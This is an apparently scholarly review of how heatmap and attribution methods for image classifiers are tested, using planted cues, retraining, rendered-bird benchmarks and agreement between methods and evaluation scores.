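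### A circle whose brightness determines the class

Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy designed a task in which the class depends on the brightness of a grey circle, and several separate ranges of brightness belong to the same class. Their first heatmaps, made with guided backpropagation, highlighted the circle's edge. That method tends to highlight edges whether or not they matter, so the researchers modified it to check whether the network also used pixels far from the edge.

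Their version works with patches instead of single pixels. They ran principal component analysis on small patches from their images, which gave them a set of patterns that account for most of the variation between patches. For each pattern p they computed

∂f(I + αp)/∂α,

the rate at which the output f changes as the pattern gets stronger at one position in the image I. This is a derivative along a chosen direction, where the direction is confined to a patch. As in guided backpropagation, however, they left out negative contributions, so the result isn't the true derivative. Each pixel's importance is the largest value over the patterns and several patch sizes. In the examples they selected, the new maps marked the interior of the circle.

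The design doesn't guarantee that the interior of each circle is the right answer, though it looks like it. Apart from the noise squares, the area around each circle is black, so the step in brightness at the edge equals the brightness of the circle. A network could get the class from the edge alone, and the edge map would then be correct. Brightening the background would help to show whether the network uses the edge or the interior, because it changes the step but not the interior.

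A true gradient could also miss the interior even when the network uses it. For example, a circle with brightness 135 is in the middle of the range from 120 to 150, so making it slightly lighter doesn't change its class and may not change its score.

Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy also plotted the average activity of hidden channels against the circle's brightness. Individual channels in the small network responded to particular ranges of brightness that matched parts of the rule. This is more direct evidence than the heatmaps because it varies the relevant aspect, brightness, over its whole range, although it measures hidden activity rather than the output.

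Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy's appendix describes networks trained on the shuffled-pixel task, so the small network's drop of about seven points is a difference between two networks. As in remove-and-retrain, the drop shows what a network can learn without shape. It doesn't show whether the original network relied on shape as well as brightness, although the paper's main text takes it as a sign that it did.

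The larger network lost less than one point. This makes sense because the smallest circle covers about 800 pixels and the largest noise square about 80. The most common brightness above zero is therefore normally the circle's, wherever its pixels are. Shape helps to find the circle, but a network with enough capacity doesn't need it.

### Two networks with different tasks

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) compare two networks for which the same pixels should matter to different degrees. Their benchmark, BAM, therefore doesn't require knowing exactly how important any pixel is. They cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them at random positions into scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. The 100,000 resulting images include every pairing of ten kinds of object with ten kinds of scene. They trained one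 ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene.

They checked that the networks had learned what they intended:

| Images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy, so each network depends on its own part of the image. A heatmap method should therefore assign more importance to the object region for the object network than for the scene network.

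Yang and Kim tested six heatmap methods this way, along with TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). TCAV trains a linear classifier to find the direction in a hidden layer that separates images with a concept, such as a dog, from images without it. It then measures whether moving in that direction raises the class score. TCAV showed the largest difference between the two networks, closely followed by Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation tended to give similar maps for both networks.

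They also trained networks to classify scenes, with a dog in every image of some scenes and in no images of the rest. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten scenes had dogs, removing it lowered accuracy from 95% to 93%. The weak point in these designs is that a network can also learn other features. The dog was a perfect sign of a bamboo forest, but since accuracy was still 78% without it, the network had evidently learned to recognise the forest too. TCAV and Grad-CAM followed the changing importance of the dog most closely.

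Using only the scene network, Yang and Kim compared the importance of a region before and after pasting an object over it. The object carries no information about the scene, so a method should give it less importance than the scenery it covers. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did so most often.

Their last test resembles a search for model metamers. They placed a dog in a scene and adjusted its pixels until the network's logits were nearly the same as without the dog. In one example, the difference between the two sets of logits had length 0.2, while the original logits had length 31.9. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient again did best. Most of the other methods gave the region much more importance with the dog than without it in over 80% of the images.

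Yang and Kim count this as a false positive, but a dog with no overall effect may contain pixels whose effects cancel. If half of its pixels raise the logit by 3 and the other half lower it by 3, a complete method should assign 3 to the first half and −3 to the second. Yang and Kim kept only positive values, so their measure would count the dog as important even if the method had divided the score correctly.

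### Planting a cue that the network must use

To force a network to use a particular cue, Zhou and colleagues made everything else in the image uninformative. They collected photographs of easily confused bird species and randomly reassigned the labels before training networks to tell two species apart. Each photograph kept its label with probability r and otherwise got the other species' label. Without a planted cue, the expected accuracy can't exceed the larger of r and 1 − r. With r = 0.5, the bird's appearance doesn't help predict the label.

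They then altered part of every photograph that had one of the new labels by adding a watermark or noise, blurring it, or changing its brightness or hue. A network that scores well above 50% must be using this alteration. A network that guessed would have less than a one in 10⁴³ chance of scoring 95% on 200 test photographs.

Of 100 ResNet-34 networks, 70 exceeded 95%. For these, Zhou and colleagues measured the share of a heatmap's total importance that fell where the alteration could appear:

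share = Σ_{i in region} |s_i| / Σ_{all i} |s_i|,

where s_i is the importance of pixel i. The region includes the place where a watermark could have been but wasn't, because its absence is a legitimate reason to choose the other label. Zhou and colleagues criticise BAM and the 2020 dog-and-bird benchmark for leaving this out.

They expected a share close to 100%, but none of the methods they tested (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69%. A random map would get 40%, because the regions covered 40% of the image on average. The maps usually detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. LIME, for example, hides parts of the image, which can easily remove a watermark but can't add one.

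Most methods also failed to give the planted cue more importance as the network became more accurate during training, or as Zhou and colleagues made the cue more visible. SHAP with watermarks was the main exception. However, SHAP is least useful for faint watermarks, where users most need help because they can't easily see the watermark themselves.

A share of 1 is a strict requirement. Suppose a watermark covers 5% of the photograph and each of its pixels gets ten times the average importance of the others. The watermark would stand out on the map, but its share would be 0.5/(0.5 + 0.95), about 34%. High accuracy also guarantees only that the network's answers depend on the cue. The network's score can still vary with other pixels, as long as it rarely crosses the boundary between the classes.

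Some of those other pixels may also be useful. If the cue is a slightly brighter corner, a network can detect it better by comparing the corner with the rest of the photograph, because overall brightness also varies between photographs. The rest is then a suppressor, like the white wall in the earlier example about paint. A map that marks the rest would correctly show that the network relies on it, but Zhou and colleagues would count this against the method.

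For labels that keep some connection with the bird, they derived the correct division from Shapley values based on accuracy. Let a be the accuracy possible with only the planted cue, only the original photograph, both or neither. Then the value of the cue is

v_cue = ½[(a_cue − a_neither) + (a_both − a_original)].

For a nearly perfect network, a_cue and a_both are 1, a_neither is 0.5 and a_original is at most r. The two values add up to 0.5, so the cue's share is at least 1.5 − r. If 80% of the photographs keep their labels, the cue's share should be at least 70%. As expected, SHAP gave a watermark less importance as r rose, but even SHAP showed no such trend for the other cues. This is weaker evidence against the methods than the results with random labels, because a heatmap divides up the score of one photograph, while this formula divides up accuracy over many.

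Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers try a heatmap method on networks trained to use a known cue, and check that the heatmaps highlight that cue, before using the method on a real network.

### Testing gradients with DiffROAR

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption behind the plain gradient map, that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. Their measure, DiffROAR, adapts remove-and-retrain. They rank the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient, make one set of images that keeps only the top k% and another that keeps only the bottom k%, and train a new network on each:

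DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%.

If the assumption holds, the difference should be positive. A random ranking gives an average difference of zero. The experiments compare ordinary training with adversarial training on four datasets. The fully connected networks in the table have two hidden layers and no convolutions.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
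|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Fully connected | Positive | Positive and clearly higher |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | Fully connected | Mostly no better than random | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative for k below about 40% | Mostly positive |
| ImageNet-10 (ten broad classes) | ResNet-18 | Negative for k below about 40% | Mostly positive |

So for the ordinary ResNets, a new network learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest. Three other convolutional designs gave similar results. With k at 20%, DiffROAR was about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training, and about 15 after adversarial training. Raising the perturbation limit during adversarial training increased DiffROAR further.

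Shah and colleagues acknowledge that DiffROAR, like remove-and-retrain, tests new networks. The negative scores show that the gradient is a poor guide to which pixels contain the most usable information, but the original network might still depend on the pixels with large gradients. When Shah and colleagues skipped the retraining, the ResNets showed a similar pattern, but the fully connected networks had positive scores after both kinds of training.

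### Why the gradient marks an uninformative block

Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square crossed by diagonal lines, which is the same for both classes. Their networks classified 99.99% of new images correctly, and blanking out the square almost never changed the predicted class. But after ordinary training, the gradient maps of both a ResNet-18 and a fully connected network highlighted the square as well as the digit.

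Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. They suggest that the gradient marks where the informative feature appears in other images as well as where it is in this one. When they put the digit at the top of every image, the gradient maps marked only the digit, as the hypothesis predicts. They also ruled out the explanation that the gradients were left over from the random starting weights, because gradients before and after training were uncorrelated.

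A simplified task shows how leakage arises. An image is now a list of ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is 1 or −1 and gives the class, and all the others are 0. Shah and colleagues prove that, for an extremely wide network with one hidden layer, a classifier with the largest possible margin between the classes has equally large gradients at all five positions where the signal can appear, and zero gradients at the other five. Up to a constant factor, the classifier in their proof is

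S = ReLU(1 + s) − ReLU(1 − s), with s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅.

For s between −1 and 1, this is 2s, so the network adds up the five numbers. If the signal is x₃ = 1, the gradient is the same at x₁ as at x₃. The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, and relies on earlier work for the conditions under which training leads to one. Trained networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

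The gradient correctly shows that the network is equally sensitive to x₁ and x₃, because a small change to x₁ has the same effect on the score as an equal change to x₃. But setting x₃ to 0 lowers the score from 2 to 0, while setting x₁ to 0 changes nothing because it is already 0. The test therefore evaluates a measure of sensitivity against a standard based on reliance. Shah and colleagues accept that the result is intuitive in hindsight, but they object that a person looking at the map would think the crossed square itself had influenced the answer.

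In the simplified task, multiplying the gradient by the input would solve the problem, because every position except x₃ is 0. The problem is harder to solve in BlockMNIST because the square consists of white lines. Integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion all marked the square too. Occlusion could mark the square even though blanking out all of it hardly ever changed the network's answer, because occlusion measures changes in the score, which can change without changing the answer.

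Adversarially trained networks marked only the digit under almost every method. The simplified task suggests why. Suppose an attacker may change every number by up to 0.35. Lowering all five numbers takes s from 1 to −0.75, so the network that adds them up gives the wrong answer. A classifier that ignores small values is safer:

S = Σ_i [ReLU(3x_i − 1) − ReLU(−3x_i − 1)], for i from 1 to 5.

Here a position counts only if its number is above 1/3 or below −1/3. After the same attack, x₃ contributes 0.95 and each of the other four contributes −0.05, for a total of 0.75, so the answer is still right. In the original image, the other four numbers are 0, where small changes have no effect, so the gradient is nonzero only at x₃.

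Shah and colleagues prove that this second classifier has the desired gradient, but only conjecture that adversarial training produces it. Their trained networks had some of the predicted properties. If the conjecture is right, adversarial training makes the gradient a better guide to reliance by changing the network, so the clean map of an adversarially trained network doesn't explain an ordinarily trained network. Leakage may also explain the negative DiffROAR scores, since objects in photographs appear in different places, but the experiments on photographs don't test this directly.

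### Cues that nobody is looking for

Researchers who plant a cue know where to look for it, but someone checking a hospital's classifier usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this difference using knee X-rays, photographs of dog breeds, and hand X-rays that show a child's stage of development. They altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag, adding stripes or blurring the background.

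To confirm that a network relied on the cue, the researchers added the cue to images that the network had put in other classes. They called the network spurious if this moved more than 85% of the images into the cue's class, and normal if the figure was below 10% for every class and cue. This tests the cue's effect on the answer directly, so it doesn't assume that training worked as planned.

They then compared heatmaps using structural similarity, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for the hand X-rays, where the ideal map marks only the tag.

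| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network with tag, and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network with tag, and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal networks, both without tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps of the spurious network mark the tag, so they can support an existing suspicion. But the maps of the normal network also mark it, though less strongly. For the dog photographs, the normal network's plain gradient was slightly closer to the ideal map than the spurious network's, at 0.76 against 0.71. A marked tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it. Some of the marks on the normal network's maps may reflect real sensitivity, since a tag can change that network's score without changing its answer.

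The last row represents a user who has only images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the problem to this user. This is clearly true of guided backpropagation, which gives very similar maps for the two networks. The other methods' maps are only weakly similar by the researchers' own scale, so they do differ. But a user usually has no normal network for comparison, and a difference between two maps doesn't point to a tag that appears in neither image. All the heatmap methods did badly with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

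TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, and gave fewer false alarms. It failed with the blur. When they tested only for medical concepts, such as the wrist, its results did not differ significantly between spurious and normal networks.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely". The table gives the median answers for the spurious network. The training-example method lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

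| Explanation shown | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but only those who saw TCAV results and knew about the possible cues rejected the network. People who saw influential training examples also gave the normal network a median of 3, so this method made them more cautious without helping them tell the two networks apart.

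*Post hoc Explanations* doesn't settle whether every method fails with unknown cues. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some may be effective, and proposes a way to compare different types of explanation on this task. Both papers plant a cue and compare explanations from networks that do and don't depend on it.

### Birds with removable parts

In most removal tests, the altered images are unlike anything in the training data. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) addresses this problem with 50,500 rendered images of cartoon birds from 50 invented species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, chosen at random from 2,592 possibilities. Because a computer draws the birds, it can leave out a part and show what would be behind it, without a grey patch or a hole.

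The training images also include birds with missing parts. If the remaining parts fit several species, the training label divides the probability equally among those species. The network has therefore trained on images like those made by removing a beak. A person familiar with the task identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly, so the images contain enough information to identify the species.

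The benchmark converts each explanation into an importance score for every part, for example by adding up a heatmap's values within the wings. This makes it possible to compare heatmaps with other kinds of explanation. Hesse and colleagues applied it to 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, using six checks:

| Check | What a good explanation does |
|---|---|
| Controlled data | Marks a set of parts that is enough to identify the species |
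| Preservation | Marks parts that keep the prediction when the others are gone |
| Deletion | Marks parts whose removal changes the prediction |
| Distraction | Leaves irrelevant parts unmarked |
| Single deletion | Scores parts in line with the effect of removing each one |
| Target sensitivity | Marks different parts when explaining different species |

They also report the share of background objects whose removal lowers the species' logit by less than 5%, because a network that responds to the whole image could make an unselective heatmap look correct.

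Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their "ground truth" is a simplification. The true account of the network is the network itself, which is too complicated to understand, so they use the effects of removing parts of the input instead. Their single-deletion check assumes that the network processes each part separately, which they acknowledge may not be true.

Redundancy makes this assumption doubtful for many of the birds. Removing one part can make two species indistinguishable only if they differ in that part alone. Each of the 2,592 combinations has 21 such neighbours, so if 50 species are drawn at random, about two thirds should have no neighbour in the set. Any four parts are enough to identify these birds. A network that had learned the training labels perfectly would give them the same probability whichever single part was missing, and the "true" importance of each part would depend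 on any small changes that remained in the logit.

The preservation check tests whether the marked parts are sufficient and the deletion check tests whether they are necessary, so redundancy can also make the two conflict. If the tail and wings are enough to identify a species, and so are the beak, eyes and feet, an explanation that marks only the tail and wings passes the preservation check but fails the deletion check, because the other three parts remain. An explanation that marks all five parts passes both, but doesn't show that either group would have been enough alone. The controlled-data check handles redundancy better because it compares the explanation with every sufficient set and scores it against the one that overlaps most. But the designer can calculate these sets without running the network, so a good match shows only that the marked parts could identify the bird, not that the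 network used them.

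## How far the tests agree on ordinary image classifiers

Ordinary photographs come with no correct map to compare a heatmap with, but researchers can still check whether different tests agree. When two tests disagree, the conclusion depends on which one is used, but neither is necessarily wrong. A gradient and a removal test can both be correct and still differ, as they do on a saturated photograph.

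### Measuring agreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. All but one said that importance values from different methods aren't directly comparable. Instead, they compare which inputs rank highest, the order of those inputs and the signs of their importance values. Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these comparisons.

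Suppose map A gives the ears 0.5, the fur 0.4, the sofa 0.3 and the wall 0.1, while map B gives them 0.5, 0.6, −0.4 and 0.1. The table compares the two maps. Regions are ranked by absolute value, and measures that need a cut-off use the top three.

| Measure | What it counts | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top regions that both maps share | 1.00 | Order and sign |
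| Rank agreement | Shared top regions in the same position | 0.33 | Sign, and near misses in order |
| Sign agreement | Shared top regions with the same sign | 0.67 | Order |
| Signed rank agreement | Same position and same sign | 0.00 | Near misses in order |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole ranking | 0.80 | Whether the differences are at the top or the bottom |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of regions in the same order | 0.83 | Whether a pair matters |

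The rank correlation is Spearman's, 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a region's two ranks and n is the number of regions. Ranking negative values below positive ones lowers the correlation from 0.80 to 0.60, so a study has to report how it treats signs.

Some of these results overstate how well the tests agree. Two random rankings of n regions share on average k/n of their top k, so the overlap expected by chance is 0.75 for the top three of four. All six measures also depend only on the ranking and signs of the values, not their sizes, so a map that assigns almost all the importance to the ears can match one that spreads it evenly.

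Comparing maps pixel by pixel can also mislead. If one map marks the odd columns of a cat's coat and another marks the even columns, they share no top pixels, although a person would say that both mark the fur. Blurring the maps fixes this but can also make unrelated maps look alike. Fu (2023), in *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*, warns that Pearson correlation is too high when both maps are mostly zero. Suppose five pixels have the value 1 in the first map and 2 in the second, and another five have 2 in the first and 1 in the second. The correlation across these ten pixels is −1, but adding 90 pixels that are zero in both maps raises it to 0.78.

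### Agreement between attribution maps

Krishna and colleagues used a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and 1,449 photographs from PASCAL VOC in which people had outlined the objects. LIME and KernelSHAP scored the outlined regions and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, feature agreement of 0.95 and sign agreement of 0.92. The gradient methods scored individual pixels. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001, and the other pairs of gradient methods also disagreed strongly.

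Krishna and colleagues suggest that agreement depends on how finely a method divides the image. This is plausible, but their comparison changes the methods as well as the size of the regions. LIME and KernelSHAP differ mainly in how they weight the masked copies of a photograph, so they should agree more than integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, since only integrated gradients multiplies by the pixel values. Outlines may also divide a photograph into very few regions, which makes a high correlation more likely. A fairer test would add up the gradient maps within the same outlines. The image results don't compare a gradient method with a masking method, so they don't show whether sensitivity and reliance agree.

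The experiments on tables and text do include such comparisons. For a network that used seven facts about a defendant to predict a risk score, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly, as the mathematics predicts, because the first pair measures rates and the second measures amounts. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, two methods usually gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was between 0.4 and 0.6, and KernelSHAP's was between 0.2 and 0.4. These figures don't apply to photographs, because neighbouring pixels are much more alike than neighbouring words.

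Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the defendant data. For each pair of methods, they chose the case where the explanations had the highest rank correlation, but participants still judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of their answers. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules such as a favourite method, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was.

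### Agreement between evaluation scores

Measuring faithfulness only helps if the scores for it agree. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested this with a convolutional network that classified 86% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They made maps with the gradient, gradient times input, a version of SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the class score back through the layers. They added an edge detector that never consults the network. Then they scored the maps on all 10,000 test images in three ways:

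- Remove up to 100 pixels, most important first, and average the fall in the class probability. A large fall is good.
- Remove the least important pixels first. A small fall is good.
- Remove pixels one at a time, and correlate each pixel's importance with the effect of removing it.

The methods ranked in opposite ways under the two removal orders. Gradient times input and SHAP did best when the most important pixels were removed first. When the least important pixels were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient times input came last.

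Tomsett and colleagues give two likely reasons. First, edge-like maps give little importance to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little information. Second, gradient times input and SHAP give some pixels negative values, and the test removed these first. The network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, and on such images removing supposed evidence against the class may lower its confidence rather than raise it. On the 1,600 images with confidence of 80% or less, both methods did better than random removal.

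They also measured how consistently each score ranked the methods from one image to the next, using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o/D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement between images and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means the same ranking for every image, 0 means chance, and researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The values ranged from 0.04 to 0.48. The highest came from removing the most important pixels first and replacing them with the average colour. Random colours lowered it to 0.22, and leaving out the edge detector, which reliably came last, lowered it to 0.37.

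A low alpha may not reflect a flaw in the score, because the most faithful method could really differ from image to image. But when alpha is low, an average over a test set is a poor guide to which map to trust for a particular photograph.

A positive correlation between the results of the two removal orders can mean that they disagree, because a large fall is good in one order and bad in the other. For SHAP, the correlation across images was 0.77. Unless Tomsett and colleagues reversed one of the scores first, which they don't mention, the images where SHAP looked best by one score were often those where it looked worst by the other. A simple explanation is that some images lose their class easily whichever pixels are removed.

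In a much larger study, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) compared 17 methods using 20 scores. For images, they used ImageNet photographs, retina scans and satellite pictures, each with two convolutional networks and a transformer. They grouped the scores by what they measure: faithfulness to the network, stability under small changes, or simplicity of the map. For each method, they tested whether its ranks across the scores in a group varied less than random ranks would.

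For KernelSHAP and two methods that average over several baselines, the scores agreed in a large majority of cases. For occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM (a relative of Grad-CAM), they agreed in only about 27%. The amount of disagreement hardly depended on the network or the dataset. Some of the other 73% of cases may hide real agreement, because some groups contain as few as three scores, and a sample that small can easily fail to show it. Still, a researcher who reports one or two scores could often have obtained a different ranking by choosing others.

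Klein and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad and VarGrad did not substantially improve faithfulness, whereas VarGrad was among the best methods in the remove-and-retrain experiments. This difference fits the suspicion that remove-and-retrain favors compact masks.

Scores can also agree because they measure nearly the same thing. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 scores on nine explainability methods and three dummy methods, such as random maps. Some scores were so highly correlated that they may be redundant, and the results for the dummy methods revealed limitations in how the scores rank methods.

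More recent work traces some of the disagreement to settings within a single method. Schlegel and Hänsch found in their flood-detection study that changing the size or shape of the replaced patches could alter a map, as changing the filler did. They also describe a 2025 study by Pihlgren and Främling, in which how the image was divided and how the masks were sampled could matter more than the attribution method. Results from two papers that both report using "occlusion" may therefore differ more than results from two different methods run with the same settings.

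### Noise in the object and in the background

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, compared maps with a test that needs no map. They collected about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, with an outline of each object, and added random noise either to the object or to the background. If a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object, a_bg the accuracy with noise on the background and ā their average, then

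relative foreground sensitivity = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā)).

The result is 1 when the gap is as large as it could be for that average accuracy, 0 when noise lowers accuracy equally in both places, and negative when noise in the background lowers it more. Accuracies of 50% and 70% give 0.25, while 80% and 100% give 1, although both gaps are 20 points. Two networks' results can therefore differ partly because one withstands noise better in general.

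In this report's terms, the test measures reliance more than sensitivity, because the noise had a standard deviation of 30 to 210 grey levels, far too large for a gradient to predict its effect.

Noise on the object usually did more harm, but for ships and birds, noise on the background often did more. To check that this wasn't just because the background covers a larger area, Moayeri and colleagues repeated the test with the total noise held equal and got similar results.

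They also made saliency maps for these networks and measured how well the maps matched the object outlines. Sorting photographs by this match helped to find misleading background features, so the maps helped suggest what to test. But they report that saliency maps alone don't reveal the differences between kinds of network that the noise test found. A map can suggest that a network responds to the water around a ship without showing how much accuracy depends on it.

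### Maps of single units

The closest agreement between a gradient-based and a removal-based method is on hidden units, not class scores. Fu studied which part of the image affects each unit in AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-18. For each unit, Fu found the 100 patches from 50,000 photographs that excited it most and the 100 that suppressed it most, then made two maps from these patches. One map averaged the absolute values from guided backpropagation. The other averaged the absolute change in the unit's response when a small square of noise covered each position.

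Fu reports "almost perfect agreement" between the two maps, measured by Pearson correlation. This is good evidence that both methods locate the area a unit responds to, but weak evidence that they agree about one photograph, because averaging over 200 patches removes most differences between images and taking absolute values removes the signs. Fu also smoothed the maps, and empty borders raise the correlation, as Fu's warning implies.

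The network's design could also produce some of the agreement. From AlexNet's third convolutional layer onwards, most guided backpropagation maps were round blobs in the middle of the part of the input that can affect the unit. Fu points out that the centre of this area feeds the unit through more connections than the edges do. Both methods could detect this difference even if they detected nothing the unit had learned. Making the same maps for a network with random weights would show how much of the agreement remains without training.

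Fu made a third kind of map by using gradient ascent to change ten of the patches step by step so that they excited the unit more, and recording where they changed. Fu reports no correlation between these maps and the others. Even a high correlation would be little evidence about preservation, because gradient ascent is used to produce a stronger response rather than different images with the same response.

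### Comparing reconstructions with the other tests

Krishna et al., Tomsett et al. and Klein et al. compared only attribution maps, so their results don't show whether preservation agrees with sensitivity or reliance. Such a comparison is awkward because an attribution map gives each region a number, whereas a pre-image is a set of whole images.

One way to connect them is to use a member of the pre-image as the baseline for integrated gradients. In the earlier example with the logit e + t for ears and fur texture, the photograph has e = 3 and t = 5, and a reconstruction with the same logit has e = 8 and t = 0. With the reconstruction as the baseline, the attribution is 3 − 8 = −5 for the ears and 5 − 0 = 5 for the texture. These sum to zero, as completeness requires for two images with the same logit, but they show two opposite effects that comparing the logits alone would miss.

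Two experiments described earlier link preservation to another test. Most attribution methods marked Yang and Kim's pasted dog although it barely changed the logits, so the tests appeared to disagree. The dog's effects on the logits may have cancelled out. In Jacobsen and colleagues' digit task, the tests' results changed together, because preserving more of the digit reduced reliance on a planted pixel. Neither experiment tested an ordinary classifier on ordinary photographs, so it is unclear how often the tests agree in that setting.

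### Whether adversarial training brings the tests together

The best evidence that adversarial training makes the tests agree more comes from comparing gradients with removal. Shah and colleagues found that DiffROAR scores for ResNets rose after adversarial training, and they saw a similar pattern when they skipped retraining. So the gradient became a better guide to which pixels the network relies on, as well as looking cleaner.

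The tests agree on which parts of an image matter more, but not on how much each part matters. Adversarial training favours a score that barely changes when a photograph is altered slightly, so a network can have low sensitivity to the fur and still no longer predict the original class once the fur is removed.

The evidence that the preservation test agrees with the other two is weaker. People recognise the metamers of adversarially trained networks better than those of ordinary ones, but this result compares networks with people, not the tests with each other. To show that all three tests agree, researchers would have to check that the features shared by a network's metamers are also the ones that its gradients mark and whose removal lowers its score.

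A network with more natural-looking maps doesn't necessarily depend more on the object. Among the ResNets that Moayeri and colleagues tested, adversarial training lowered relative foreground sensitivity, so background noise did more harm relative to noise on the object. Contrastive training, which learns by matching related images or images with text, had a similar effect. Moayeri and colleagues froze each network and trained a new last layer for their ten classes, so the results describe the original features combined with a new classifier. They are still a good reason not to treat a clean map from an adversarially trained network as proof that it ignores the background.

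### Why agreement is not proof

Suppose a network uses either the ears or the fur, and two methods for telling which are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 49% of cases and both are wrong in 9%, so an answer they agree on is right about 84% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they agree every time but are still right only 70% of the time. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence when the methods' errors are independent, even though they agree less often.

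Attribution methods often share a source of error. Gradient times input, integrated gradients with a black baseline, and occlusion with a black square all fail to detect a network's use of black pixels, so all three would assign no importance to a killer whale's black parts even if painting them white would change the network's classification.

Evaluation scores can share errors too. The three simplicity scores in Klein and colleagues' comparison agreed almost completely, but they doubt the result. Grad-CAM and similar methods scored as more complex than most others, although their maps look more localised and less noisy. All three scores treat each pixel separately, so a compact patch scores the same as an equal number of pixels scattered over the image, and a few scattered dots score as simpler than one larger patch.

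Two tests sometimes agree because of how they are defined. Møller and colleagues compute the deletion curve by removing the least important pixels first, whereas the usual version removes the most important first. If their deletion and insertion curves use the same filler, the deletion area is one minus the insertion area for every map. A map that does well on one must therefore do well on the other, even if it exploits the network's response to incomplete images. The second score adds information only if the two curves use different fillers.

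Training can also create agreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of a network's training objective. The resulting network may be easier to explain, but the agreement is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right, because the network was trained to produce it. It is also not evidence about a network trained without that objective.

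Agreement is more informative when the methods have different weaknesses and a control shows that they don't agree about everything. Tomsett and colleagues' edge detector is a useful control because it doesn't use the network. If two maps match each other no better than either matches the edges in the photograph, their agreement may come from the photograph alone.
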